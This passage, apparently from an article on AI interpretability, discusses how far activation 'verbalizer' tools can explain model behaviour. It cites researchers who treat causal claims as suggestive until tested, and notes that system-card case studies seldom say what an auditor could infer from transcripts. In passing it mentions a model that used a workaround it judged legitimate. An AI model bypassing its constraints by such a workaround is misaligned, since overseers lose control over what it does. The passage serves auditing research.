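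Still, developers use these tools to support claims about causes. If Anthropic says that a model considered its workaround legitimate, that is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also point out that most case studies in Anthropic's system cards do not report what an auditor could have concluded from the transcript alone. Karvonen's team described to Claude Opus four behaviours that verbalizers had helped to explain, including the unexpected replies in Russian, and it could guess the cause of each.
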